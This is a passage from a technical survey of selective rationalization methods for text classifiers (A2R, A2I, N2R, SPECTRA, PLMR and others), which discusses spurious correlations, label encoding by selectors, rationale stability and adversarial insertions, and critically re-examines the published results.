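p · |d| · (m − TF-IDF(w)) / Σ (m − TF-IDF(v))

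where |d| is the document's length, m is its highest TF-IDF score and the sum covers all its words v. The average probability is p, usually between 0.05 and 0.3, and the top-scoring word is never at risk. The random replacements are themselves unlikely to be strong indicators of a label. At test time there is no noise.

If the selector uses a comma to encode "negative", the predictor now often receives a different word instead, so the comma becomes less useful than "stale". But the noise doesn't change which positions are selected, so a code based on word position could still work. The method can also penalise ordinary words that belong in a rationale. In one review, the trained model left out "film" from a passage that annotators had marked in full.

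Storek and colleagues used A2R with BERT in all their tests. On film reviews, adding noise raised F1 from 27.6 to 33.3 and accuracy from 82.4% to 87.9%. On fact checking, F1 rose from 36.7 to 39.5, but accuracy fell from 82.1% to 78.2%.

### Correlations already in the data

None of these changes would stop a selector from explaining a smell rating with "delicious", which is a good predictor of it in the full beer collection. *Invariant Rationalization*, which Chang, Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, assumes that the training texts come from several known groups, or environments. It looks for words whose relation to the label is the same in every group:

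P(label | kept words, environment) = P(label | kept words)

Suppose reviews containing "delicious" have a good smell rating 90% of the time in one group and 60% in another, while those containing "fragrant" have one 85% of the time in both. If nearly all reviews come from the first group, ordinary training favours "delicious", but only "fragrant" predicts the rating equally well in both groups. The revised training compares a predictor that receives the review's group, called its environment, with one that doesn't, and penalises the selector if the extra information helps.

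Inter_RAT, which Yue and colleagues published in 2023, is based on backdoor adjustment, a formula from causal inference:

P(label | do(words)) = Σ P(label | words, c) · P(c)

The sum is over the values of c, a factor that influences both the words and the label. Suppose that half of all reviewers like their beer overall. Regardless of the words they use, 90% of these reviewers and 30% of the others rate the smell positively. If 90% of reviews with "delicious" come from people who like the beer, the smell rating is positive in 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.3 = 84% of them. The adjusted figure is 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.3 = 60%, the same as for all reviews, so "delicious" no longer appears informative about smell.

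*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Inter_RAT scored below the original method on all three beer aspects at the lowest selection rate, for example 48.2 against 58.7 for palate. But Lei and colleagues had already removed most of the correlation from these reviews, so Inter_RAT had little to correct.

Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, change the training data instead of the loss:

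1. Train a selector on the original reviews.
2. In a copy of each review, replace the selected text with text that expresses the opposite judgement, and reverse the label.
3. Train a new selector on the originals and the copies together.
4. Return to step 2 with the new selector.

For example, a review might say "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic." If the selector picks the first sentence, the copy says the beer smells terrible and tastes fantastic, and its smell label is negative. The praise for the taste now appears with both labels, so it no longer helps predict the smell rating.

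The selector sometimes picks the wrong sentence. If α is its error rate, and replacements are about the wrong aspect equally often, Plyler and Chi's formulas reduce to

P_new(label | smell) = (1 − α) · P(label | smell) + α · P(label)

P_new(label | taste) = α · P(label | taste) + (1 − α) · P(label)

In an example based on Plyler and Chi's figures, the smell sentence predicts the label with a probability of 0.90 and the taste sentence with 0.85, where guessing gives 0.50. If the first selector is wrong 27% of the time, the new probabilities are 0.79 and 0.59. This makes the two sentences much easier to tell apart, so the next selector should make fewer errors. If the first selector is wrong 60% of the time, the probabilities become 0.66 and 0.71, and further rounds strengthen the wrong signal. Plyler and Chi prove that the error rate converges to a low value only if it starts below a threshold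 and there is enough data. They assume that the desired signal is initially the more informative one. They report better agreement with human rationales than their comparison methods on all eight datasets, two of which came from a language model.

### Correlations that selection creates

Liu and colleagues' study of 2025 asks what can go wrong when the data contains no misleading correlation. Suppose 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain full stops. A full stop then says nothing about the label. But if the selector keeps one in 80 of the positive reviews and in only 20 of the negative ones, 80% of the kept full stops come with a positive label. In their notation, T is an uninformative pattern, Y the label and g the selector:

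P(Y | T) = P(Y), but P(Y | T, g) ≠ P(Y)

Earlier methods treat the selected words and their labels as a sample from the data, even though one particular selector has filtered them. Puli and colleagues define essentially this situation as encoding, and Liu and colleagues explain how it could start by accident. A slight imbalance in the first selections is enough for the predictor to begin treating full stops as a sign of a positive review, and the selector then lowers the loss by increasing the imbalance. They show a positive beer review for which the original method selected only a full stop, though they call the example cherry-picked.

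Their main evidence is an experiment with about 30,000 training reviews labelled for smell. They trained a selector with only the length and switch penalties, so that it kept a random 10% of each text, and then trained a predictor on these extracts. This predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to that of a predictor trained on full texts. The full-text predictor was only about 58% accurate when given the same extracts. They conclude that the extracts contain little sentiment and that the first predictor must have learned to use meaningless patterns.

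The 58% is weak evidence that the extracts contain little sentiment, because the full-text predictor was never trained on fragments. A predictor that Yu and colleagues trained on random words was 74.3% accurate on passages about appearance. Random words from a whole review will contain less about the right aspect, but a predictor trained on them could still score above 58%.

The 95% is also hard to interpret because the same predictor did poorly on validation reviews. A code from joint training should carry over to new reviews, since the selector applies it there too. In Hu and Yu's tests with a coded selector, accuracy stayed high even though the rationales were useless. In the random-extract experiment, the selector's training didn't depend on the labels, so it gave the selector no incentive to choose differently for positive and negative reviews. High accuracy on the training texts and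 poor accuracy on new ones is the usual sign of overfitting, which Liu and colleagues mention. The experiment shows that a predictor can fit patterns in nearly arbitrary extracts, which could start the feedback loop they describe, but it doesn't show that the loop occurs in ordinary joint training. Training on the same extracts with shuffled labels would have shown how much of the 95% was memorisation.

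### An attacker that looks for misleading words

A2I adds a third network, the attacker, which selects words from the same text to make the predictor choose a wrong label. For two labels, its loss is

−log g(wrong label | attacker's words)

The predictor gets an additional loss, which is lowest when it gives both labels a probability of 0.5:

−½ · log g(positive | attacker's words) − ½ · log g(negative | attacker's words)

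Training alternates between the attacker and the other two networks. When there are more than two classes, the program picks the wrong label at random, and the predictor should give every class the same probability.

Suppose the predictor has learned to assign a probability of 0.9 to "positive" when it sees a full stop. Negative reviews contain full stops too, so the attacker only has to keep one. The additional loss is then 1.20, compared with a minimum of 0.69, and the next update weakens the link between full stops and the positive label. If the predictor relies on "crisp and fresh" instead, the attacker will have trouble finding that phrase in negative reviews.

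But genuine evidence for the wrong label also occurs. The negative beer review contains "lovely amber colour", and A2I would train the predictor to be undecided about it. Liu and colleagues calculate what happens to a positive phrase that the selector keeps in a share P₁ of positive reviews and the attacker keeps in a share P₂ of negative ones. The predictor's probability of "positive" settles at

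(P₁ + P₂/2) / (P₁ + P₂)

If the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, this value is never below 0.75, so the predictor still correctly associates the phrase with positive reviews. For a phrase that appears in 60% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, the value is 0.93.

The same formula gives a probability of 0.75 for the full stop if the selector keeps it in every positive review and the attacker keeps it in every negative one, so the predictor still isn't undecided. A2I helps because the full stop now leads to a higher prediction loss (0.29) than the genuine phrase (0.07). Without the attacker, such a code could bring the loss close to 0. A2I thus makes codes less rewarding but doesn't remove them directly.

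To check the attacker, Liu and colleagues trained it alongside the original method without using it to correct the predictor. It changed the predicted label in a large majority of cases. With the correction, the rate fell to around 50%. They take the high rate as proof that the original predictor had learned meaningless patterns, but an attacker can also succeed by selecting meaningful positive words, such as "lovely amber colour", from a negative review. The fall to 50% is partly to be expected, because the correction trains the predictor to be undecided about the attacker's selections.

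At about 10% selected, A2I raised F1 both for the original method and for FR:

| Aspect | Original | Original + A2I | FR | FR + A2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Beer, smell | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Beer, palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |

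These models used GRUs, a type of recurrent network. When the beer models kept 20% or 30% of the words, A2I improved on the original method by 0.9 to 7.6 points. The improvement is consistent, though each text result comes from a single random seed. For appearance, about two of the nine points may come from A2I keeping slightly more words (10.8% against 10.1%). The largest gain, for hotel service, is over a score taken from the FR paper. Accuracy on that aspect was 97.5% without A2I and 97.0% with it, so the better overlap didn't lead to better predictions.

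### Selecting by the size of a vector

*Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduces N2R, which removes the prediction loss from the selector's training. MMI stands for maximum mutual information, the objective of L2X and, in effect, of the ordinary prediction loss. Once the selector has found part of the evidence, finding the rest improves this objective only slightly. If "flat" raises the probability of "negative" from 0.5 to 0.95, the loss falls by 0.64. If adding "stale" then raises it to 0.99, the loss falls by only 0.04, so the gradient for "stale" is weak, even though people would mark both words.

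To test this, Liu and colleagues took human rationales for beer reviews, replaced some of their words with random words from the same review, and gave the result to a trained predictor. As the share of original words rose above about 60%, accuracy and loss improved more slowly, but the norm of the predictor's final representation (the vector it computes just before its last layer) grew faster. The norm is the square root of the sum of the vector's squared entries.

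N2R therefore trains the two networks on different losses:

selector: −log ‖Enc(kept words)‖

predictor: −log g(true label | kept words)

The length and switch penalties still apply. The reasoning comes from work on detecting unfamiliar inputs. A trained layer's weight matrix tends to produce long vectors for inputs along a limited number of directions learned from data, and vectors close to zero for inputs at right angles to them. A large output norm should therefore mean that the network has learned to use the input.

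The selector's loss no longer contains the label, so it doesn't directly reward the selector for signalling the label through its choice of words. But if the predictor relies on commas, commas may produce large norms too, and the selector would then keep choosing them. A large norm also doesn't guarantee an effect on the prediction, because words may lengthen the vector only in directions that don't affect the last layer's output.

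With about 15% of the words selected, the average F1 scores over five seeds were:

| Aspect | Original | A2I | N2R | N2R + prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 66.5 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer, smell | 65.8 | 67.6 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel, service | 46.8 | 47.1 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 | 36.5 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

Adding the prediction loss back to the selector's training gave the best results. This fits the explanation, since the prediction loss gives a strong signal early in training and the norm gives a stronger one later. For hotel service, the paper claims that N2R alone improves on A2I by 5.1%, but this figure uses the combined method's score of 49.5. N2R's own score of 48.6 gives an improvement of 3.2%.

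A2I's gain on hotel service was 13.6 points in the earlier results, with about 10% of the text selected, but is only 0.3 points in this table. Its gain on appearance fell from 9.0 points to 0.6. A2I's advantage clearly depends on the setting, though this isn't a failed replication because the selection rates differ. The two studies share most of their authors, who had no obvious reason to run A2I badly.

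With a fifth of the words selected, N2R scored 37.4 on film reviews. The comparison scores, taken from the Inter_RAT paper, were 35.7 for Inter_RAT, 34.9 for A2R, 28.3 for Invariant Rationalization and 24.1 for the original method.

### Better overlap and faithfulness

Nearly all of these gains are in overlap with human annotation, which measures plausibility. Each change to the training also produces a new predictor. A higher F1 may mean that the new predictor relies on words people would choose, but it doesn't mean that the explanations now describe their predictors more accurately.

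In N2R's test on bird photographs, the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the published example, the original method selected mostly water and a small part of the bird, while N2R selected the whole bird. Over the full test, overlap with the birds' outlines rose from an F1 of 35.0 to 49.1, and accuracy from 81.3% to 86.5%. N2R's model is probably the better classifier, but the original method's highlight in the example was still a reasonable account of its predictor's input, which was mostly water.

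Overlap gives indirect evidence when close to zero. A model that is 84% accurate with an F1 of 0.2 must be getting the label from something other than the words people consider relevant. The difference between F1 scores of 48.8 and 57.8 is much less informative, because a selector can keep sensible words and still signal the label through its choice among them.

The beer annotations are also unbalanced. For appearance, 923 of the 936 annotated reviews are positive, so a selector could keep the praise in positive reviews but only a comma in negative ones and still get almost the same F1 as one that chose the right words in both. The hotel annotations are balanced, but with about 200 reviews per aspect, small differences in F1 are uncertain.

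Storek and colleagues also measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency. On film reviews, where noise raised F1 by about a fifth, comprehensiveness went from 0.03 to 0.04 and the sufficiency gap from −0.03 to −0.04. On reading comprehension, F1 rose from 19.3 to 23.8 and neither faithfulness score changed. These scores are hard to interpret for predictors that never trained on full texts, but they don't suggest that closer agreement with people made the predictions depend much more on the selected words.

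## 2021–2025: how easily the selected words change

Scores for overlap, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are averages over many texts, so they don't show whether the beer review would keep the rationale "taste is flat and stale" if someone retrained the model or replaced one harmless word. Since 2021, several studies have looked at this more directly, and in some of them the selected words changed much more than the predictions did.

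### Four kinds of instability

A selector with random gates can draw a different mask each time it processes the same text. Each mask is still an accurate record of the words the predictor received that time. Guerreiro and Martins (2021) note in *SPECTRA* that most methods select words deterministically at test time, so variation between samples mainly affects training.

Variation between training runs is harder to avoid. Different random seeds produce different models, and if one selects "flat" and another "stale", both rationales may be faithful, because the models may rely on different words. But the disagreement is evidence against a claim about the data, such as that "flat" is what makes reviews like this one negative.

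A small edit to the input text doesn't change the model. If "I poured half of it away" becomes "I tipped half of it away", a reader would expect the same rationale. A different rationale shows that the selector is sensitive to something the reader considers irrelevant, but the predictor may still use the newly selected words.

Someone may also insert text to mislead the model. If the model selects the inserted words and changes its prediction because of them, the rationale shows the cause of the error, as a faithful explanation should. Such tests show how much the selected words can change, but not how often they change on ordinary texts.

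Stability doesn't prove faithfulness either. A program that only imitates human highlighting could give the same rationale after every harmless edit.

### Replacing one word

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* tests small edits on SST, the film-review sentences with five sentiment labels. Zheng and colleagues used Bastings and colleagues' code to train one model with HardKuma gates and several with 0-or-1 gates trained by REINFORCE. They kept the REINFORCE model whose selection rate was closest to the HardKuma model's. The HardKuma model selected 24.9% of the words and was 47.3% accurate, while the REINFORCE model selected 23.1% and was 43.3% accurate.

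They edited one noun, verb or adjective at a time:

1. Hide the word and let BERT propose 30 words that would fit the gap.
2. Collect the original word's synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning.
3. If any word is on both lists, insert the one that BERT ranks highest. Otherwise, leave the original word alone.

For example, "piece of action moviemaking" became "slice of action moviemaking". Five graduate students each checked 20 edits. They judged that 91 of the 100 edits kept the sentiment, and that the original rationale would still support the prediction in all 91.

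The main results count only edits that left the model's predicted label unchanged:

| Words that entered or left the rationale | HardKuma | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 77.4% |
| One | 25.5% | 21.4% |
| Two | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Three or more | 1.2% | 0.1% |

The selection therefore changed in 33.5% of cases for HardKuma and 22.6% for REINFORCE. Usually only one word changed, but that is a noticeable part of an explanation about four words long (a quarter of a 17-word sentence).

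The models differed more in where the changes occurred. For REINFORCE, 78.3% of the changes affected the replaced word, compared with 29.6% for HardKuma. Changes to the replaced word aren't very surprising, since the selector had to judge a new word. Combining these shares with the table gives about 30 changes to other words per 100 edits for HardKuma and about 5 for REINFORCE. HardKuma's changes to other words were often five or more words away from the edit.

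The changes were spread across most sentences. Adjectives and adverbs, which carry most of the sentiment, were relatively stable. In the REINFORCE model, adverbs made up 12.9% of the selected words but only 2.4% of the changes, while verbs made up 16.6% of the selected words and 30.2% of the changes. This suggests that many of the changed words mattered little to the prediction.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether people could anticipate the selector's behaviour. Graduate students with knowledge of machine learning studied ten examples of selections before and after an edit. They then answered 20 questions, each asking them to tell a real pair of selections from a mismatched one. They got 45 of 80 answers right, compared with an average of 40 expected from guessing. Eighty answers are too few to rule out a little skill (the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 67%), but the participants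 couldn't predict the selections reliably.

### Has the model's reason changed?

Some edits that were meant to be harmless broke the grammar or changed the meaning. In the published examples, "there just is n't much to laugh at" becomes "there just be n't much to laugh at", and "volume" becomes "mass" in a phrase about loudness. A selector may react to these changes. The predicted label can also stay the same while its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so an unchanged label doesn't prove that the model treated both sentences alike.

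A defender of these models could also argue that a changed rationale may be correct. The model may have learned different associations for "writer" and "author", so its reasons may differ between the two versions. A text can also contain several sufficient rationales, in which case choosing a different one isn't a mistake. The students' judgement that the old rationale was still adequate doesn't answer this argument, because it concerns plausibility, not faithfulness.

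For some changes, though, the model's design rules out part of this defence. Suppose that "poured" becomes "tipped" and the rationale changes from "flat and stale" to "taste is flat". Neither rationale includes the edited word, so with the old mask the predictor would receive the same input as before and output the same probability. The old words are therefore as sufficient as before, and only the selector has responded to the edit. There may be a systematic reason for its response, but the rationale doesn't show it. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many of the changes were of this type.

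If the edited word is in the rationale, the edit changes the predictor's input, and running the predictor on the edited text with both the old and new masks can help interpret the result. Suppose the label had a probability of 0.90 before the edit. If the probability falls to 0.60 with the old mask and returns to 0.90 with the new one, the selector has replaced weakened evidence, which is a good reason for a change. If both masks give 0.90, the predictor can use either selection equally well, so presenting one as *the* reason overstates how necessary it was.

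Knowing how close each gate was to the cut-off would also help. A word can enter the rationale when its probability of being kept rises only from 0.49 to 0.51. With HardKuma, every gate above zero counts as selected, so a move from 0 to 0.3 counts as a change but a move from 0.3 to 1 doesn't. Replacing "poured" with several synonyms could show whether the selector follows a rule. If "tipped", "threw" and "drained" all cause the same change, the selector has probably learned something about "poured". Unrelated changes would suggest that many selections are near the cut-off and easily disturbed.

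### SPECTRA: selection without sampling

Guerreiro and Martins remove the random sampling altogether. Their selector gives each word a score sᵢ, and the program finds the gates zᵢ, between 0 and 1, that maximise

Σ sᵢ · zᵢ + Σ rᵢ · zᵢ · zᵢ₊₁ − ½ Σ zᵢ²

subject to a budget, Σ zᵢ ≤ B. Here rᵢ is a bonus for keeping two neighbouring words, which encourages phrases. The squared term lets the gates change gradually with the scores, so backpropagation can train the selector. The solver comes from Niculae and Martins (2020), in *LP-SparseMAP*, which deals with problems of this kind inside neural networks.

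Without the bonus, the solution is simple. The program subtracts the same number τ from every score, clips the results to between 0 and 1, and chooses τ so that the gates fit the budget. For an invented example with a budget of 2, τ is 0.5:

| | stale | flat | taste | but | lovely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Gate | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

If the score of "taste" rises by 0.03, its gate rises by 0.02 and the gates of "stale" and "flat" each fall by 0.01. The same text and parameters give the same gates in both training and testing, and the gradient doesn't depend on a random draw.

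Three gates are open in this example although the budget is 2, because the budget limits the sum of the gates, not how many are open. If all the scores were ten times as large, the gates would be 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. That would give a clear highlight, but clipped gates pass no gradient, as with HardKuma.

Guerreiro and Martins compared SPECTRA with four methods that use random gates in training. The table gives average F1 scores over five seeds, with the lowest and highest in brackets:

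| Method | Film sentences, prediction | Hotels, prediction | Beer, overlap with people | Hotels, overlap with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.76 (0.71–0.80) | 0.66 (0.62–0.69) | 0.19 (0.13–0.30) | 0.16 (0.12–0.30) |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 0.78 (0.76–0.80) | 0.56 (0.34–0.64) | 0.17 (0.14–0.19) | 0.14 (0.13–0.18) |
| Gumbel-softmax | 0.70 (0.67–0.72) | 0.83 (0.73–0.92) | 0.27 (0.14–0.39) | 0.36 (0.27–0.48) |
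| HardKuma | 0.80 (0.80–0.81) | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) | 0.52 (0.37–0.57) |
| SPECTRA | 0.80 (0.79–0.81) | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) | 0.37 (0.34–0.40) |

SPECTRA and HardKuma predict about equally well, and their performance varies little between seeds. SPECTRA's overlap with human rationales varies much less between seeds than HardKuma's, although HardKuma's average overlap is higher on hotel reviews. The other three methods tended to select the whole text or nothing, so Guerreiro and Martins forced those methods' rationales to a fixed length at test time, as Jain and colleagues had done. This may partly explain the three methods' low scores.

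SPECTRA's limit on length is probably an important part of what makes it more consistent, since the lack of sampling doesn't by itself explain its stability. Guerreiro and Martins also tested fusedmax, a deterministic form of attention that can give words a weight of exactly zero but doesn't limit how much text it keeps. On the beer reviews, it kept 3% of the text with one seed and 98% with another.

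### Similar predictions, different selections

HardKuma's results on beer reviews show that similar prediction errors can accompany very different rationales. Across five seeds, the mean squared error stayed between 0.016 and 0.020, while overlap with human rationales ranged from 0.00 to 0.90. Guerreiro and Martins report that some runs selected no words at all. A model that selects nothing has to predict the same rating for every review, yet even the worst error was only 0.003 above SPECTRA's average of 0.017.

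Chrysostomou and Aletras found a similar pattern on film sentences. Over five runs, HardKuma's F1 score for prediction averaged 77.6 with a standard deviation of 1.4, while the share of words selected averaged 56.8% with a standard deviation of 26.2. Some runs must therefore have kept a much larger part of each sentence than others, with little difference in the score. The share varied much less on Yelp reviews, where it averaged 7.4% with a standard deviation of 0.7. The variation also depends on the set-up, since Guerreiro and Martins' HardKuma models kept between 12% and 19% of the words in film sentences.

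Such differences make results from a single seed hard to interpret, and all of the text experiments with A2I, the method that trains against an attacker, use a single seed. Liu and colleagues argue that testing twelve combinations of dataset and selection rate is enough to show that the improvements aren't due to chance. A2I improved on the original method's overlap in all twelve. If it had no effect and the comparisons were independent, this would happen about once in 4,000 times.

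This is good evidence that A2I helps on average, but any single gain could be much smaller or larger with a different seed. One seed also can't show how often training fails completely, as it did in some HardKuma runs. Using the same seed for both methods doesn't solve this, because A2I trains an additional network and the two training processes soon diverge.

Liu and colleagues used five seeds for their experiments on graphs (networks of connected points) because training was less stable there. A2I raised the average F1 from 36.4 (standard deviation 3.8) to 40.0 (2.5) on one graph dataset, and from 43.2 (3.6) to 44.6 (2.5) on the other. Both gains were smaller than the original method's standard deviation across runs.

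Rationales can differ between seeds even when the F1 score is the same. Suppose people marked ten words in a review, and two runs each select five of them. Both runs have an F1 of 0.67, but they may have no words in common. Measuring stability between runs requires comparing the words they select in each text.

### Sentences inserted to mislead

If a selector leaves out irrelevant text, the predictor should be harder to mislead. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested this by adding a sentence to each test text without changing the correct label. Random words and sentences from Wikipedia lowered scores by only one or two points. Sentences written to resemble relevant evidence, such as "The tea looks horrible" added to a positive review of a beer's appearance, had a much larger effect.

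The table shows accuracy before and after the insertion, except for SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage and the score is F1. The information-bottleneck model is by Paranjape and colleagues.

| Task | BERT, full text | Information bottleneck | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
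| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer, appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotels, cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that rationale models are generally more robust on four of the five tasks, since their scores fall less. But their scores fall less partly because they start lower. On SQuAD, the full-text model still has the highest score after the insertion. Rationales make a large practical difference for the beer reviews and a moderate one for fact checking with the information-bottleneck model.

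On the hotel reviews, both rationale models did much worse than the full-text model. Chen and colleagues inserted sentences such as "My car is dirty" and found that the information-bottleneck model selected "dirty" or "clean" 98.5% of the time. When the sentence used "old" or "new" instead, the model selected that word half the time. The selector had apparently learned to select "dirty" in hotel reviews regardless of what the word described. Its rationale is still informative here, because a reader who sees "dirty" highlighted in a sentence about a car can tell what probably went wrong.

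The position of the misleading sentence also mattered. On SQuAD, the information-bottleneck model's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last. Training on human rationales didn't help. In fact checking, it made the model select the inserted sentence in about 88% of texts instead of 56%, and the loss of accuracy grew from 5.2 to 8.8 points. Evidently, a model can learn to find human-marked evidence in ordinary texts without learning to reject inserted text that resembles it.

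Training the selector to leave out inserted text was more effective. Chen and colleagues added two random Wikipedia sentences to each training text and penalised the selector for choosing them. The information-bottleneck model's accuracy on misleading fact-checking texts rose from 82.6% to 87.0%, close to its accuracy on unaltered texts.

Chen and colleagues suggest that robustness is a better test of how much the rationale matters to the decision than overlap with human highlights. Robustness tests whether the selector keeps irrelevant text away from the predictor, but not whether readers will correctly understand how the predictor uses the selected words. The hotel model failed, yet its rationale made the failure easy to understand.

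### Changing the rationale but not the prediction

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, looked for insertions that change the rationale and leave the prediction alone. They had full access to the trained models, so their results show what a determined attacker could achieve. They also compared these insertions with hand-written sentences of the kind that Chen and colleagues used. For SPECTRA on beer reviews, the results were:

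| | Insertions aimed at the rationale | Hand-written sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.67% → 91.13% | 91.07% → 76.92% |
| Overlap with human rationales | 38.56 → 26.94 | 38.30 → 37.04 |
| Share of inserted tokens selected | 51% | 15% |
| Share of original selection kept | 58% | 83% |

The insertions aimed at the rationale lowered overlap by almost a third but accuracy by only half a point. The hand-written sentences lowered accuracy by 14 points and hardly changed overlap. Stability in one measure is therefore no sign of stability in the other. SPECTRA's results also show that deterministic selection doesn't protect a rationale from changes to the text.

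The altered rationales may still be faithful. SPECTRA's predictor receives the inserted tokens that the selector chose, so the highlight accurately shows the predictor's input. But SPECTRA kept 83% of the originally selected words that people had also marked, compared with 58% of its original selection as a whole, so the predictor may have based the same label on the same useful words and ignored the additions. The highlight doesn't distinguish between these two groups of words. Rerunning the predictor without the inserted tokens would show whether they affected the label.

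Zhang and colleagues ran 200 tests with five rationale methods on five datasets and found the same weakness throughout. When they tested an updated version of Lei and colleagues' method on beer reviews, the selection shifted towards punctuation and other meaningless tokens in 57.0% of the affected reviews. The share of words selected by the information-bottleneck model appeared more stable only because the model selects a fixed share at test time. When they let it sample its selection instead, the share changed more.

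Insertions chosen for one model also affected other models, though less strongly. Neither using BERT nor training on human rationales prevented the changes. Zhang and colleagues also tried a form of training that makes predictions more robust, but it didn't make the rationales much more stable. For a recurrent network on film reviews, the insertions changed the rationales more after this training than before.

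## 2022–2026: selection with pretrained transformers and language models

BERT usually classifies text more accurately than the small recurrent networks in most rationale experiments, so one might expect it to select better words too. In several experiments with joint training, it selected worse ones. Yuan and Yu (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared BERT with GRUs on ratings of a beer's smell. The table shows the overlap with human rationales (F1):

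| Method | BERT | GRU, one layer | GRU, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 32.0 | 41.8 | 44.9 |
| Invariant Rationalization | 33.2 | 44.1 | 45.0 |
| FR | 39.5 | 50.2 | 53.7 |
| G-RAT | 38.4 | 52.9 | 56.5 |

A larger GRU did better with every method, but BERT scored 10 to 18 points below the GRUs. The reviews had at most 120 tokens. Yuan and Yu took BERT scores from the paper on CR, a causal method from 2023, so they didn't tune both types of network in the same way.

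Liu and colleagues also tested A2I, their method with an attacker, on BERT. With about 10% of the words selected, the F1 scores were:

| Method with BERT | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 20.0 | 27.6 | 22.8 |
| A2R | 25.9 | 29.8 | 25.4 |
| CR | 28.0 | 39.0 | 26.5 |
| FR | 26.4 | 34.8 | 30.9 |
| FR + A2I | 33.6 | 40.5 | 33.3 |

The best of these scores are far below the 57.7, 66.9 and 62.6 that FR with A2I reached on GRUs, but the set-ups differ too much to attribute the whole gap to BERT. The first three rows come from the CR paper. Liu and colleagues followed its settings and left out the penalty for switches that they used with GRUs. Without that penalty, a selector can pick scattered words, whereas people mark phrases.

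The methods may also select different amounts of text. On appearance, the original method had a precision of 48.7% and a recall of 11.7%. If people marked 18.5% of the words, as in Liu and colleagues' data, the model selected about 4% of the text. The fairest comparison in the table is between the last two rows, which Liu and colleagues produced themselves. A2I added 7.2, 5.7 and 2.4 points to FR's scores.

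### Where a gate has to act

BERT is a transformer, a network whose layers use attention to update every token's vector. The base version has twelve layers, and each combines a token's old vector with a weighted average computed from all the tokens. If "but" has a weight of 0.1 in the first layer's average for "stale", the new vector for "stale" carries some information about "but". After twelve layers, it may carry information about every word in the review.

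Setting the vector at "but" to zero after these layers doesn't undo this, because the predictor can still use what the vector at "stale" contains about "but". To remove a word completely, the gate must act on the word vectors before the predictor's first attention layer, and the predictor must compute everything else from the gated vectors. The selector can process the full text with any number of layers, as long as it passes only the mask to the predictor.

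The same rule applies to recurrent networks, whose hidden states also carry information from one word to the next. BERT adds a position vector to each word vector, so if the program replaces only the word's vector with zeros, the position information remains. The predictor can then detect which positions are empty, and those positions could still serve as a code.

### Similar vectors and easy labels

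Yuan and Yu argue that mixing also makes the selector's task harder. If every token's vector contains much the same information about the review, the selector has trouble telling "stale" from a full stop. To measure this, they calculated how much the vectors within a text vary:

trace(Σ) = sum over all vector entries of the variance between tokens

The result is zero if all the tokens have the same vector. On hotel reviews, it was much lower in the last layer than in the others for all six networks tested (the base and large versions of BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa).

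This measure also falls if the vectors become shorter without becoming harder to distinguish. Halving every vector divides it by four, but a selector could compensate by learning larger weights. Yuan and Yu's plots of BERT's attention weights are better evidence. They show that, in one part of the network, different tokens attend to the text in clearly different ways in the early layers and in almost the same way in the last layer.

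The predictor can also cause problems. Yuan and Yu trained a BERT classifier and a GRU classifier on appearance ratings until they performed equally well, then tested them on smell and palate. BERT did better on both. Yuan and Yu conclude that BERT strengthens misleading correlations between aspects, but it may simply have learned in pretraining that words like "metallic" and "bad" are negative, whatever they describe. In either case, a BERT predictor can work out an appearance rating from a remark about taste, which gives the selector less reason to find the sentence about appearance.

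Yuan and Yu also counted reviews in which the model predicted the right label from apparently meaningless words. A review counted if the selection included at most 20% of the human-marked words and the share of the selection made up of punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles or conjunctions reached a set threshold. With the original method on BERT and a fifth of the text selected, 47.7% of the test reviews counted at a 30% threshold and 12.4% at a 50% threshold. They report lower rates for the GRU model.

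The 30% threshold is too low to identify meaningless selections. In the beer review that begins "A lovely amber colour", ten of the twenty tokens belong to the listed types, so even a random selection would usually pass. The 12.4% figure is more convincing because it shows that predictions can be correct when the selections contain little of the marked evidence, though it doesn't show whether the predictor used a code or evidence that the annotators hadn't marked.

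### PLMR: selecting in the middle of BERT

Yuan and Yu's own method, PLMR, takes the selector from the earlier layers of a pretrained network, where the token vectors still differ more. In BERT-base, the first seven layers form the selector and the remaining five the predictor. The last two of the selector's layers remove words in stages:

1. A transformer layer updates the vectors of the tokens.
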